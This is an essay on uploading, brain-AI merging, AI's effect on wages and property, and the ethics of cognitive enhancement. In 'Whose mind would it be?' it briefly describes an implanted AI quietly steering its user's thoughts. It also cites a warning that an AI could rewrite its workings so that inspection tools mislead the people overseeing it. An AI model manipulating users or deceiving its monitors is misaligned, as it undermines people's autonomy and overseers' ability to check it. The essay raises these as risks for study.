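Parfit begins with a traveller who commutes to Mars by "Teletransporter". A scanner on Earth destroys his body while recording the state of every cell, and a machine on Mars builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. His wife has done this often, and there is nothing wrong with her. Then a new scanner leaves him alive on Earth but damages his heart, so he has only a few days to live. His duplicate on Mars tries to console him by promising to look after his family and finish his book. The two men can talk to each other, so they are two people.

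Uploading raises the same problem with a computer in place of Mars. Chalmers supposes that technicians copy Dave's brain into a computer without harming it, which leaves a "BioDave" and a "DigiDave". BioDave seems to be the real Dave. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how merely destroying BioDave could make him Dave.

On the bodily view he couldn't, and scanning that destroys the brain is death. Psychological theorists have more trouble, because both Daves inherit Dave's mind and one person can't be two. Many of them add a rule that a person survives only if exactly one future person continues their mind. Oddly, if copying a mind is enough to continue it, this rule implies that someone who went home unharmed after a scan would cease to exist when technicians started running the copy.

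Parfit thinks we should stop caring about identity. He considers being destroyed and replicated "about as good as ordinary survival", because the duplicate has everything worth wanting in a future self. Chalmers thinks optimists should similarly say that Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave, even though he isn't strictly identical to either. Chalmers instinctively leans towards optimism, but he would hesitate to let anyone destroy his brain.

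Schneider argues against people like Kurzweil, who compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The water changes constantly, but the pattern can last for years. She replies with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays to have his mind moved into an android. When the scan ends, he is horrified to find himself still lying in the tube. The android takes over his possessions and legal identity, and Jake lives out his days in a colony on the moon. Schneider concludes that having the right pattern can't be enough, and that a person also has to follow a continuous path through space and time, as the man who walked out of the laboratory did.

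Chalmers has pointed out that some things can move without following a continuous path. A university, for example, can move to another town by decree. But a university exists largely because people agree to recognise it, whereas Jake would still be dying on the moon even if everyone agreed to recognise the android as him.

Another objection, from Jonah Goldwater's *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, is that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, like a novel that exists in many copies, whereas the leading theories of identity assume that it is a particular thing. Believers in uploading can answer that a mind is like a running program, which is as concrete as the computer it runs on. But they still have to show that stopping the program in one place and starting it in another produces the same mind instead of a new one.

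In the 2020 survey, 54% of the philosophers who answered thought that replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be death, and 28% thought it would be survival. They were much more evenly divided about the teletransporter, with 40% answering death and 35% survival. Some of the difference probably comes from doubts about whether software can be conscious. The majority may be wrong, but a healthy person who uploaded to keep up with AI would be risking their life on that, with far more to lose than Jake, who could have died at any moment anyway.

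Copying is also a poor way to keep one's place. If the technicians leave the original alive, BioDave is still an unaugmented man in a world run by AI, and he now has a faster rival with the same memories and a claim to his savings. If they destroy the original, he benefits only if the optimists are right. Parfit would say that Dave can be almost as glad of DigiDave's prospects as of his own. But *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* points out that transhumanists who give up the ordinary view of identity must explain why anyone should want to survive as a posthuman. Susan Blackmore, in *She won't be me*, goes further than Parfit and thinks that each conscious moment brings a new, short-lived self. Someone who believed this would have little reason to fear uploading and no selfish reason to pay for it.

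### If the machine part felt nothing

A copy could have all of Dave's memories and still have no experiences. Chalmers tries to rule this out by asking what would happen to Dave's experience if machines gradually replaced his neurons with artificial ones that did exactly what the originals had done. His experience might vanish when the machines replaced one particular neuron, but it is hard to believe that a single neuron could make that difference. It might fade instead. Halfway through, Dave might see only in black and white, yet he would describe a sunset as he always had and sincerely believe that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it implausible that a conscious person could be so wrong about their own mind. He concludes that the experience would most likely stay.

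Some philosophers think that only living things can be conscious, and can reply that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. Chalmers uses the same example but thinks consciousness is more like computation, and a simulated computer really does compute. His argument shows that the alternatives would be very strange, which is some evidence for his view, but consciousness is strange on every theory. The argument also assumes perfect replacements, and a company's first few models would probably be imperfect. In the survey, 39% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27% rejected it.

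Schneider proposes a "chip test" of whether a chip can support consciousness. Surgeons would replace tissue in a part of the brain responsible for some aspect of consciousness, and researchers would ask the patient whether anything was missing. If the patient reported that colours had disappeared, the chip would have failed. A report that nothing was missing would be weaker evidence, because a perfect replacement would produce the same report whether or not it supported experience. Chalmers expects most people to lose their doubts once friends and relatives have had partial replacements and behave normally. He is probably right, but those friends and relatives would behave the same way even if he were wrong that the replacements preserve consciousness.

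If microchips can't support consciousness, what happens to a person depends on how far they merge. Scientific American's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* explains that replacing parts of the brain with such chips would diminish or end a conscious life. Uploading would leave no conscious person, although the upload might still act like one, for example by voting and paying rent. Someone who only added an implant would keep their own experience, but the AI, Musk's third layer, would not be part of it. The AI would think without awareness, and the person would experience only the results that reached their brain.

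A conscious machine part would create a different problem, because it might be a second mind with its own interests. Some philosophers believe that when surgeons cut the main connections between the halves of a brain, two people come to share one body. A person joined to a conscious AI might likewise be two minds, each referring to itself as "I".

### Whose mind would it be?

Suppose the person does survive, with their consciousness intact, but the machine does most of the thinking. It could influence them without planting a false belief. It might bring some memories to mind sooner than others, make one option feel a little more promising, or produce a faint sense of satisfaction after certain thoughts. The person would reason honestly from whatever came to mind. Over the years their choices would shape their values, and those new values would make them more receptive to the machine's next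 suggestions.

People have some protection against ordinary persuasion because they can usually tell where it comes from. They know that an advertisement is trying to sell them something, and they can put it aside and ask a friend. Musk hopes that the AI's ideas will feel like the person's own. If he succeeds, people won't be able to tell which ideas came from the AI. They will also be using the AI to help them judge whether to trust it.

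Turner and Schneider discuss a version of the psychological view on which the story people tell about their own lives is part of what makes them the same person over time. A device that recorded someone's life and arranged it into a story might help a person whose memory was failing, but software might then choose which events mattered instead of the person. On most psychological views the person could survive this, because each stage of their mind would still come from the one before, even though someone else would increasingly be deciding what they thought.

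Merging with an untrustworthy AI doesn't solve this problem, because connecting to a person's brain doesn't change the AI's goals. Being able to inspect the AI's thinking might help, but niplav warns that an AI that understood both human psychology and the inspection tools could alter its own workings so that what the tools displayed manipulated the viewer. Confining the implant to a few regions of the brain would be only a partial safeguard, since those regions affect the others.

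A company's updates could also reshape its customers' thinking without anyone intending harm, if engineers kept whichever version led to fewer cancellations. Schneider says that individuals and the wider culture, not AI companies, should decide the shape of the mind. Individuals could hardly make that decision freely if the company could alter their thinking afterward.

### When the maker stops supporting an implant

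Some patients have already lost reliable support for their implants after the maker changed its plans. The Californian company Second Sight made the Argus II, which gave limited vision to people blinded by a disease of the retina. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images to a small computer, which controlled 60 electrodes on the retina. More than 350 people received an Argus II. Second Sight stopped making it in 2019 to work on a brain implant, then ran short of money in 2020 and laid off most of its staff. In 2022 *IEEE Spectrum* reported that users could no longer count on repairs or replacement parts. One man needed an MRI scan, and his doctors couldn't reach anyone at the company to ask whether the scan was safe.

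Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, came to regard her experimental brain implant as part of herself. It warned her when a seizure was likely, which gave her the confidence to lead a more normal life. After NeuroVista, the company behind the implant, ran out of money, Leggett and her husband tried to buy it, but surgeons removed it, and she grieved for it for years.

Leggett and the Argus users could still think without their devices. Someone whose reasoning ran partly on a company's computers would be in a much weaker position. If the company raised the subscription price, they would have to use that same reasoning to decide whether to pay, and it would stop working properly if they refused. The harm from leaving would depend on whether the AI had supplemented their brain or replaced part of it. A customer with an intact brain would return to ordinary human ability, unless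 their own skills had withered. One who had replaced brain tissue could lose memories, skills or their life. Turner and Schneider recommend supplementing the brain because the bodily view might be true. Another reason is that only supplementing lets a customer cancel safely.

The law could give merged people some protection. Governments could require companies to set aside money for long-term maintenance, publish their designs if they closed, and let customers move to another provider. Courts might also decide that an implant that someone's thinking depended on was part of that person, and treat switching it off more like assault than like repossessing a car. But merged people would need a government willing to enforce these rules against the company for the rest of their lives, so they would depend on politics as much as their unaugmented neighbours did.

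## Whether people who are not needed can keep income and power

If merging is dangerous and leaves people dependent on politics anyway, unaugmented people might do better to stay as they are and rely on wages, on what they own, or on using their votes to claim part of what AI produces. They have a fair chance of keeping an income this way, but power would be much harder to keep.

### Trading with a better worker

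Economists often respond to the fear that AI will take every job by citing the theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo published in 1817. It explains why two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything. The gain depends on what each party gives up to make a thing, not on how fast they make it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system can write 100 contracts or draw 20 garden plans in an hour, while a person can write one contract or draw one plan. The AI could write five contracts in the time it takes to draw one plan. If the person draws a plan and trades it for three of the AI's contracts, both gain. The person gets three contracts for an hour's work instead of one, and the AI gets a plan in the time it takes to write three contracts instead of five.

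In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin apply the idea of opportunity cost to the fear that a superintelligence would regard people as people regard ants. Even ants might have something to trade, because any AI that spends time on one task gives up another.

The theory guarantees that some trade is worthwhile, but not that anyone can live on the proceeds. In the example, the AI could draw the plan itself in three minutes. If an hour on the system costs $2, those three minutes cost $0.10, so nobody would pay the person more than $0.10 for the hour the plan took. In any job, an employer who cares only about the result won't pay a person more than the cost of the computing power that could do the same work.

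Ricardo's argument about comparative advantage concerned countries, which don't disappear when their exports become cheap, but workers have to earn enough to eat. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), the economist compared people to horses, which cars now outperform at almost every transport task. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in something, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, because most of them could no longer earn the cost of their feed. Hanson thought people and machines might both always have jobs if there were only a few of each. People are in danger when companies can build as many machines as they like.

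### Restrepo's model

The wage ceiling rises and falls with the price of computing power. If every chip were busy with something valuable, computing time would be expensive and it would be worth hiring people to save it. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, a Yale economist and member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, works out where wages would settle in the long run. He assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work, including physical work, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

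Restrepo divides work according to whether growth depends on it. An economy can't keep growing for long without more energy, food and scientific research, so he calls the work that produces them a bottleneck. He calls crafts, literature and hospitality supplementary, because the economy could grow without more of them and their price would not rise sharply.

AI would end up doing part of every bottleneck job, even those in which people have a comparative advantage, although people may still work alongside it. If people alone grew the food while AI did everything else, food production would stay roughly fixed while other output rose, until the shortage of food held back the whole economy. Companies would then gain by moving some computing power into farming.

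In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, the economy's output becomes

output = A × (Q + H)

Q is the total computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace everything people do, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. Each worker earns A times the computing power needed to replace them, and workers' share of all income is

H / (Q + H)

The number of people limits H, but Q keeps growing, so the share tends towards zero.

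Restrepo estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second, and one human brain somewhere between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would therefore still have at least 8,000 times the computers' capacity. If computing power doubled every year, a made-up but not unreasonable rate, computers would match the combined capacity of those brains in about 13 years on the lowest estimate for the brain and 23 on the highest. At that point workers would receive half of all income, and ten years later about 0.1%.

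They would not necessarily be poor. Restrepo proves that total wages in his model never fall below their level before AI. If they did, some workers could gain by setting up a zone without AI and producing what they used to produce. A wage of $0.10 an hour also looks less frightening if AI does nearly all work that cheaply, because most of what people buy would become very cheap.

But workers in the zone would need land and energy, and so would the AI companies outside it. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if anything besides human skill and computing power is scarce. He answers that AI would help increase the supply of land and energy, and that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor". Humanity as a whole owns them, but a tenant owns labour and no land. If rents rose faster than wages, the landlord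 could gain more than the tenant lost, and total income would still rise. The tenant would then face the future Hans Moravec described, in which robot industries price people out.

The proof also covers workers as a group, not each individual worker. A surgeon earns a lot partly because surgeons are scarce. In the model, that premium vanishes once AI takes over the last task that required the skill, and pay settles at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Pay falls gradually if a shortage of computing power is delaying automation, but it can drop at once if chips are plentiful and automation only requires a better algorithm.

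### Work that people want a person to do

The ceiling disappears if a customer wants a human and won't accept a substitute. Restrepo mostly rejects this possibility. He doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist if an AI were as good as the best therapists, knew its patients perfectly and never got tired. He also doubts that a parent would keep a sick child from a superhuman AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. In his view, enough computing power can make up for almost any missing quality.

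This argument is persuasive about medicine, where patients mainly want to get better. It is much less persuasive when customers are paying partly for a particular person, because more computing power would not turn a program into that person. Chess fans, for example, still follow human champions, and few watch the much stronger programs play each other.

If the owners of AI always spent a tenth of their income on work that AI could not replace, the workers' share of income could not fall to zero, however many chips there were. Restrepo concludes that it does fall to zero because he assumes AI can replace every kind of work at some finite cost. He expects people to keep doing most of the work in hospitality, live performance and entertainment, mainly because it wouldn't be worth automating. They would earn less than it would cost to have AI do the work, since otherwise companies would automate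 it.

The customers would also need money. An AI company has no use for a human singer except to please its human owners, so a singer who owned nothing could sell songs only to people who owned something. This work would spread the owners' income around without giving the workers any claim to it. If a few thousand families owned nearly everything, the economy might resemble a country house with a very large staff. Fame is also unevenly distributed among performers. Many people play chess well, but few make a good living from tournaments.

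### The American labour share in 2026

American workers are already receiving a record low share of income. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The year is on track to be the first since records began in 1929 in which workers get less than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) also reports a record low, using a different measure.

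The fall in labour's share of income is consistent with Restrepo's model but is weak evidence for it, because nobody has established the cause. The fall began long before modern AI. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows labour's share of nonfarm business income at 66.2% in late 1960 and 53.7% in early 2026. Phillips notes that workers' bargaining position has worsened markedly in the past five years.

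In a speech on 12 November, Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, discussed possible causes of the fall in labour's share of US income. He said that changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital explain part of the fall, but not all of it (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). Researchers have proposed three explanations for the rest: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and workers' weaker bargaining power. AI could eventually strengthen all three, but Barr said there has been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). The economist Gregory Daco told Roytburg that the economy's surprising productivity gains predate AI (*Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, 2026).

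Profits have grown faster than wages, so workers can earn more while their share of total income shrinks. The difference between pay and share matters for people who hope to live on investments.

### Living on investments

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes an economy that runs on brain emulations, or "ems". Companies copy the minds of a few hundred exceptionally productive people as often as they like, and competition between the copies pushes wages down until they barely cover the cost of running an em. He told MIT IDE that all humans would have to retire, but would collectively be rich and quickly get richer.

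Humans would be rich because, before the ems arrived, they owned everything the em economy grew out of. Hanson lists real estate, shares, bonds and patents, and calls it a reasonable hope that ordinary humans will become "the retirees of this new world". He describes them as marginalised the way industrial society marginalised subsistence farmers. Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book for Econlib (2016), thought "marginalised" was a bizarre word for people who were "mostly enjoying a comfortable retirement".

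Many people own very little, so humanity as a whole could be rich without most people being rich. According to EconoTimes, Barr said the wealthiest tenth of American households hold nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth and the bottom half hold about 2%. In a separate survey, 31% of respondents didn't have the cash for a $500 emergency expense.

In his TED talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson says that people without much property will need to acquire enough of it. He advised MIT IDE's readers to make sure in advance that everyone has assets or insurance, because the change could take only five years once it begins. Someone who can't find $500 can't buy a stake in the AI economy, so his advice works for them only if someone else pays.

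People with savings could lose ground too. Suppose a family's investments grow by 5% a year after living expenses, while the economy and its total wealth grow by 20% a year. Over 20 years, the family's wealth multiplies by 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7, and total wealth multiplies by 1.2²⁰, or about 38. The family's share of total wealth falls to 2.7/38, or about 7%, of what it was.

This family could be very comfortable. If food and clothes cost what they used to, it can buy 2.7 times as much of them. But it can afford only about 7% as much of anything whose price has kept up with the economy, which might include land in a major city, political advertising or a seat on a company's board. If unaugmented people as a group started with 60% of the voting shares in AI companies and their holdings followed the same path, they would end up with about 4% and lose control of the companies, even if nobody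 took any shares from them.

They could try to prevent this by owning whatever grows fastest. An investor with stock in every company would earn the same 20% as other investors, but would have to reinvest nearly all of it to keep the same share. Families with modest savings would fall behind because they would need some of that money for bills. The richest could keep pace, since a billionaire can live very well on a fraction of 1% of their wealth. An AI that owned property and had no dependants could reinvest everything.

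Many families would also start with the wrong assets. Barr noted that Americans between the middle and the top tenth of the wealth distribution commonly own housing, which has grown in value more slowly than business equity.

### Whether the law would still protect owners

Shares and title deeds are worth something only while courts enforce them. Hanson replies that working people today don't kill retirees and take their property. He thinks this is partly because so many people have ties to someone retired, and partly because taking it would threaten the legal and financial system that everyone relies on. Ems would need that system for their own contracts and savings. They would also eventually slow down and retire, and would then be as vulnerable to seizure as humans were.

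The argument also applies to any AI systems that own things and trade with one another. If they took everything from humans, each would have reason to wonder whether the same could happen to it. An older AI might worry about newer models much as people worry about AI, and so might favour rules that protect owners who can no longer compete.

This is a good argument against open robbery, but governments can also use laws to take property in an orderly way from people with little political influence. In 1887 the US Congress passed the Dawes Act, which broke up Native American reservations into individual plots and let the government sell much of the remaining land to settlers. Native American land fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934. Meanwhile, the settlers' titles stayed secure and the country's financial markets kept operating. English commoners lost shared land in a similar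 way, through more than 5,000 acts of Parliament.

A future government could legally force people to sell their land, without confiscating anything, by taxing it at a rate that AI companies could easily pay and most people couldn't.

Hanson's analogy with the retired is also weaker for the AI systems that exist in 2026. Ems would be copies of human minds, with memories of human families, but a language model has no such ties. Even with ems, the difference in speed would make human property less secure. A typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a human, so the year or two that Hanson expects their era to last would feel to them like one or two thousand years, and few property rights in human history have survived that long.

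### The intelligence curse

People with neither wages nor property would need the state to support them. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) doubt that it would. Their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* is named after the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries with great natural wealth to serve their citizens badly. A government funded by taxes on workers gains when those workers are healthy and well educated, while one funded by oil can neglect them and still collect its revenue.

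Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies the same incentive, with much higher stakes. They argue that once revenue comes from data centres, governments and companies no longer get a return from spending on schools, salaries or welfare that helps the unemployed back to work. Kulveit and colleagues raise a similar worry about taxes, but Drago and Laine focus on what powerful people would choose to do.

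*The Intelligence Curse* raises concerns about who holds power as well as about poverty. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, argues that AI that replaces labour would entrench whoever already holds power. People have often risen, or changed their societies, by offering talent or effort that someone needed. *The Intelligence Curse* warns that present power structures might become "permanent and frozen" if money could buy that talent directly.

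### What happened in oil states

Research on oil states supports part of this comparison. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross published a study of 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, which found that countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He found evidence that their governments used low taxes and generous spending to reduce public demands for a say in government, and that they spent more on security forces. Oil made Equatorial Guinea one of the richest countries in Africa per person, but most of its people stayed poor, and the president, who had seized power in 1979, stayed in office.

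The correlation between oil and dictatorship might arise because dictators happened to rule the places with oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tested this in 2011 by tracking individual countries over time, some from 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their oil income rose. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the damage appears only after the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil and began to collect profits that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, oil strengthens rulers when the money reaches them directly. AI profits currently go to private companies, so their effect on democracy could depend on whether governments come to own those companies or come under their influence.

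Norway is the best-known exception. It was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when companies found oil there in 1969. The government later put its oil income into a fund, which was worth about $2 trillion by 2025. Since 2001 it has followed a rule that limits what it spends from the fund to roughly the expected return. Botswana, which has diamonds, also did far better than the curse would predict. In 2006 the economist Halvor Mehlum and colleagues found that natural wealth slowed growth only in countries with weak institutions.

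Norway's experience with oil shows that citizens can secure a share of a windfall if their institutions are strong before the money arrives. It is weaker evidence about a state that doesn't need its citizens, because most Norwegians still work outside the oil industry and pay taxes.

The small Gulf monarchies are closer to that case. Qatar's citizens make up only about a tenth of its population, and migrants do most of the work. Yet the citizens get free education and healthcare and often a secure government job, while many migrants get low pay and few rights. The state looks after the people whose work it needs least, which counts against the idea that governments only take care of useful people and is encouraging for anyone who mainly wants an income.

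But these citizens have little power over their rulers, who have reasons besides kindness to be generous. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, the king of Saudi Arabia had reason to fear a revolt, and he announced about $130 billion in new benefits, including housing and public jobs. A ruler with automated police and soldiers would have less reason to fear a revolt.

### Votes without strikes

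In democracies, people can keep political power even when the economy doesn't need their work. British pensioners do little paid work, but they vote in large numbers and politicians are afraid to upset them. Since 2010, British governments have promised to raise the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5%, and they have nearly always kept the promise.

Votes work because officials, police and soldiers act on the result. If a government ignores an election, these people can refuse its orders, and everyone else can strike. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped, whereas in his AI economy "we would not be missed". He is writing about purpose, but a government that did not need people's work could also ignore an election without fearing refused orders or strikes. People might still hold elections, but they would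 have to hope that whoever controlled the machines accepted the result.

An oil well produces the same income for any ruler who seizes it, but AI systems might be built to obey the courts and refuse to help anyone cancel an election. A would-be dictator could then own the data centres and still lack a working army. This safeguard would require AI that reliably follows such rules and a company that could not secretly remove them. An AI with aims of its own could be worse than oil, since neither the government nor the citizens would control the revenue.

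### A tax or a stake

Restrepo mentions that governments could share the income from AI through a universal income, or treat computing power as a public resource, like land, and distribute the returns.

Public claims on AI profits, such as taxes, can keep pace with those profits better than private savings can. A 10% tax brings in 10% of the profits however fast they grow, while the family in the earlier example, whose investments grow by 5% a year, falls steadily behind. But a legislature can repeal a tax quickly. Taking shares away from millions of households is slower and more conspicuous, and would frighten other owners. A public fund that held shares in AI companies would fall between the two. It would be harder to abolish than a tax, but it would need to reinvest much of its income to keep its share, which would leave less to pay out.

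Whichever form people chose, they would do better to settle it early, while governments still needed them. Workers might also need less redistribution if AI companies kept competing. Barr said AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", and small businesses would then share in the gains, or a handful of companies could end up with most of them. He said nobody knows how widely people will share the benefits.

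In late 2026 American voters still had some influence over whether people who are not needed could keep income and power. Reuters reported that a backlash against the rapid build-out of AI had helped decide the November midterm elections.

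## Equality and choice between augmented and unaugmented people

Votes and public funds protect unaugmented people only as long as others treat them as equals. If brain implants made some people far more intelligent than anyone alive today, those people might conclude that unaugmented people could no longer run their own lives, or that unaugmented people's interests counted for less. Even if they concluded neither, they might do so well that almost everyone else would have to get augmented to keep up.

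### Wikler's guardians

Most societies restrict the freedom of adults with severe cognitive disabilities. A court may appoint a guardian to manage their money or decide where they live, and some places don't let them vote. People mostly accept this when it prevents serious harm. In a 2009 book chapter, the philosopher Daniel Wikler asked whether much more intelligent people could do the same to everyone else. If the augmented were as far above ordinary adults in intelligence as ordinary adults are above people with guardians, they could give the same justification, and ordinary adults would already have accepted it. Robin Hanson's blog post *Future Incompetence* quotes Wikler as concluding that the augmented would be within their rights.

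One reply is that competence is a threshold. Drivers need eyesight good enough to read a number plate from a set distance, and they don't become unsafe because somebody else has sharper eyes. An adult who knows what a mortgage is and what happens if they stop paying can decide whether to take one out, even if someone else would understand it better. *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* defends the liberties of ordinary adults on classical liberal grounds. It accepts that competent people may restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but denies that this lets enhanced people do the same to people with normal abilities.

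Wikler answers that the threshold can move. He observes that people with mild or moderate intellectual disabilities often don't seem dull to themselves on certain farms, but do once they move to the city. The majority arranges the city to suit itself, and the others become incompetent there though their abilities haven't changed. An augmented majority could likewise redesign contracts, medicine and courts for its own use. Unaugmented people would then fall below a threshold that they meet today, and would need protection from dangers the redesign had created. Wikler denies that anyone has a natural right to a society arranged so that they can cope with it.

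Some accounts of competence make this easier. Roberts (2017), in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, wants to protect people from paternalism by giving them a right to be left alone once they show that they can acquire knowledge, choose means to their ends, and form and revise a plan for their life. But how well they must do these things depends on how risky the decision is. If everyday decisions became riskier, more people would fail to meet the standard. Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, would drop the threshold altogether. He thinks anyone deciding whether to respect a choice really weighs the person's abilities against the harm the choice would do, its importance to the person and the drawbacks of overruling them. On that view, ordinary adults would have no fixed threshold to protect their choices when an augmented guardian foresaw a disaster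 that they couldn't see.

The threshold therefore protects unaugmented people only if they keep some say in how society is designed. They would do better to borrow an argument from disabled people. Under the United Nations convention on disability rights, adopted in 2006, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and states must give them the support they need to use it. With a patient adviser and a contract in plain language, a person may be able to make a decision that a guardian would otherwise make for them. Unaugmented people could ask for the same help, perhaps from an AI that explained things honestly. They would have a stronger claim to it if they had already offered it to others. Wikler asks whether people are right to be suspicious of guardians, or object only because they would be the ones placed under guardianship.

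Augmented people might exclude unaugmented people from collective decisions rather than act as their guardians. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, notes that adults already run political institutions that children may not join and that some disabled adults cannot understand. Greatly enhanced people might claim a similar right to coordinate in more sophisticated ways without everyone else. Unaugmented people could then keep all their votes, but the parliament they elected would no longer decide very much.

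### Could augmented people matter more?

A guardian can believe that the person in their care matters as much as they do. A more disturbing possibility is that augmented people would have a higher moral status, so that their interests would count for more. Fukuyama feared that they would claim superior rights, and the claim might be correct.

Allen Buchanan argues in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that enhanced people would not have a higher moral status than unenhanced people. He treats personhood as a threshold. Anyone who can act for reasons, hold others to account and answer to them in turn is a person, and all persons have the same moral status. Some people do these things far better than others, but nobody thinks a brilliant judge has a stronger right to life than a muddled one, and Buchanan thinks the same would hold if enhancement improved these abilities further. He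 also says that nobody has described what a threshold above personhood would be, though he accepts that this may only be a failure of imagination.

Jeff McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, is less sure. He notes that most people call human life inviolable, yet accept that killing one innocent person could be right if it were the only way to prevent the murder of enough others, say a thousand. He then imagines "supra-persons", who live much longer than we do, can enjoy life more, and have mental abilities that exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the cleverest animals. He finds it plausible that killing one ordinary person could be right to save only 950 or 900 supra-persons, and that killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people.

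These numbers needn't reflect a difference in status. A supra-person who would have lived happily for centuries loses more by dying, just as a woman of 20 loses more than a woman of 90, and few people conclude that the young have a higher moral rank. In his other argument, McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about merely adding to existing abilities, but points out that self-consciousness grew out of the abilities of animals and is now different in kind. Further enhancement might produce something equally new. For example, a supra-person might feel another person's experiences directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view, which would be a better basis for acting morally than empathy.

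McMahan concedes that such speculation proves nothing, but he distrusts the idea that there is exactly one threshold and that it happens to lie just beneath us, calling it "too congenial to be true".

Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, thinks a moral status higher than that of persons is likely and that people should avoid creating anyone who has it. He compares moral status to a language school. Students with quite different abilities can belong in the same intermediate Spanish class, but one who improves enough moves up to the advanced class. People already recognise three levels of moral status: rocks have none, animals that can feel have some, and persons have more. The ability to reason could improve without limit, so Agar expects at least one more level above persons. He argues that ordinary people couldn't describe what it takes to reach that level, because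 anyone who really understood the reasoning involved could do it and would already qualify.

Three levels are not much to generalise from. Agar adds that people should defer to sincere beings who reason better than they do, as a student defers to a mathematician. But these beings would have an interest in the case they were judging, whereas a mathematician gains nothing when a student accepts that 0.999… equals 1. People have also generally given animals more protection as they have learned more about animals' minds, so better reasoning might narrow the gaps in status instead of adding one.

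Agar argues against creating "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than ordinary people, even though he assumes they would treat everyone exactly as morality required. No doctor would put a monkey with Parkinson's disease ahead of a human patient on a waiting list, and researchers already give monkeys lethal diseases to find treatments for people. Researchers may not sacrifice a person in this way, however useful the results. Agar suspects that this is because persons have the highest status of anyone involved. If post-persons existed, ordinary people would lose that position, and as close relatives they would make ideal subjects for experiments. They would have no grounds to complain about the experiments, only about the earlier decision to create beings with such strong claims. Agar concludes that nobody should risk creating post-persons, because nobody has a duty to.

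Another explanation Agar considers is that researchers may not sacrifice people because people can reason. People would still be able to reason whatever other beings came to exist, and this explanation fits the usual understanding of human rights at least as well. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons are possible but not that creating them must be wrong, since they might bring benefits large enough to make up for the harm. *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* argues that radically enhanced beings would have a lower moral status than ours, because they would be less vulnerable.

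Agar's argument is also harder to apply to an adult who wants to augment herself. Nobody wrongs a possible being by not creating it, but forbidding her to have the operation would restrict someone who already exists. A government that accepted the argument would have to set a limit on how intelligent she could become.

### Why refusing could become expensive

Equal moral status would be little comfort to someone who lost her job to an augmented rival. *Enhancement and Civic Virtue* notes that critics of enhancement, including Fukuyama and the writer Bill McKibben, have warned of an arms race in which people keep augmenting themselves to stay ahead of one another. This can happen even if everyone would prefer that nobody had started.

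Suppose that Anna and Ben are competing for a promotion worth 10 points to either of them. If they are equally able, each has an even chance, which is worth 5. An implant guarantees victory over an unaugmented rival, but its price, the surgery and the risk cost its owner 3. With these invented numbers, they can expect the following:

| | Ben stays unaugmented | Ben augments |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna stays unaugmented** | Anna 5, Ben 5 | Anna 0, Ben 7 |
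| **Anna augments** | Anna 7, Ben 0 | Anna 2, Ben 2 |

If Ben stays unaugmented, Anna gets a payoff of 7 by augmenting and 5 by refusing. If Ben augments, she gets 2 by augmenting and 0 by refusing. She does better with the implant whatever Ben does, and the same is true for him. They both augment and get 2 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had refused. Nobody has forced them to augment, but neither can do better by refusing alone.

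The trap depends on the implant having fairly small drawbacks. If they took 6 points from each person, Anna would be worse off augmenting, whatever Ben did. In 2026, brain surgery is so risky, and does so little for a healthy person, that almost no one enters this competition. Safer and cheaper implants would benefit people who want them, but would also put more pressure on people who don't.

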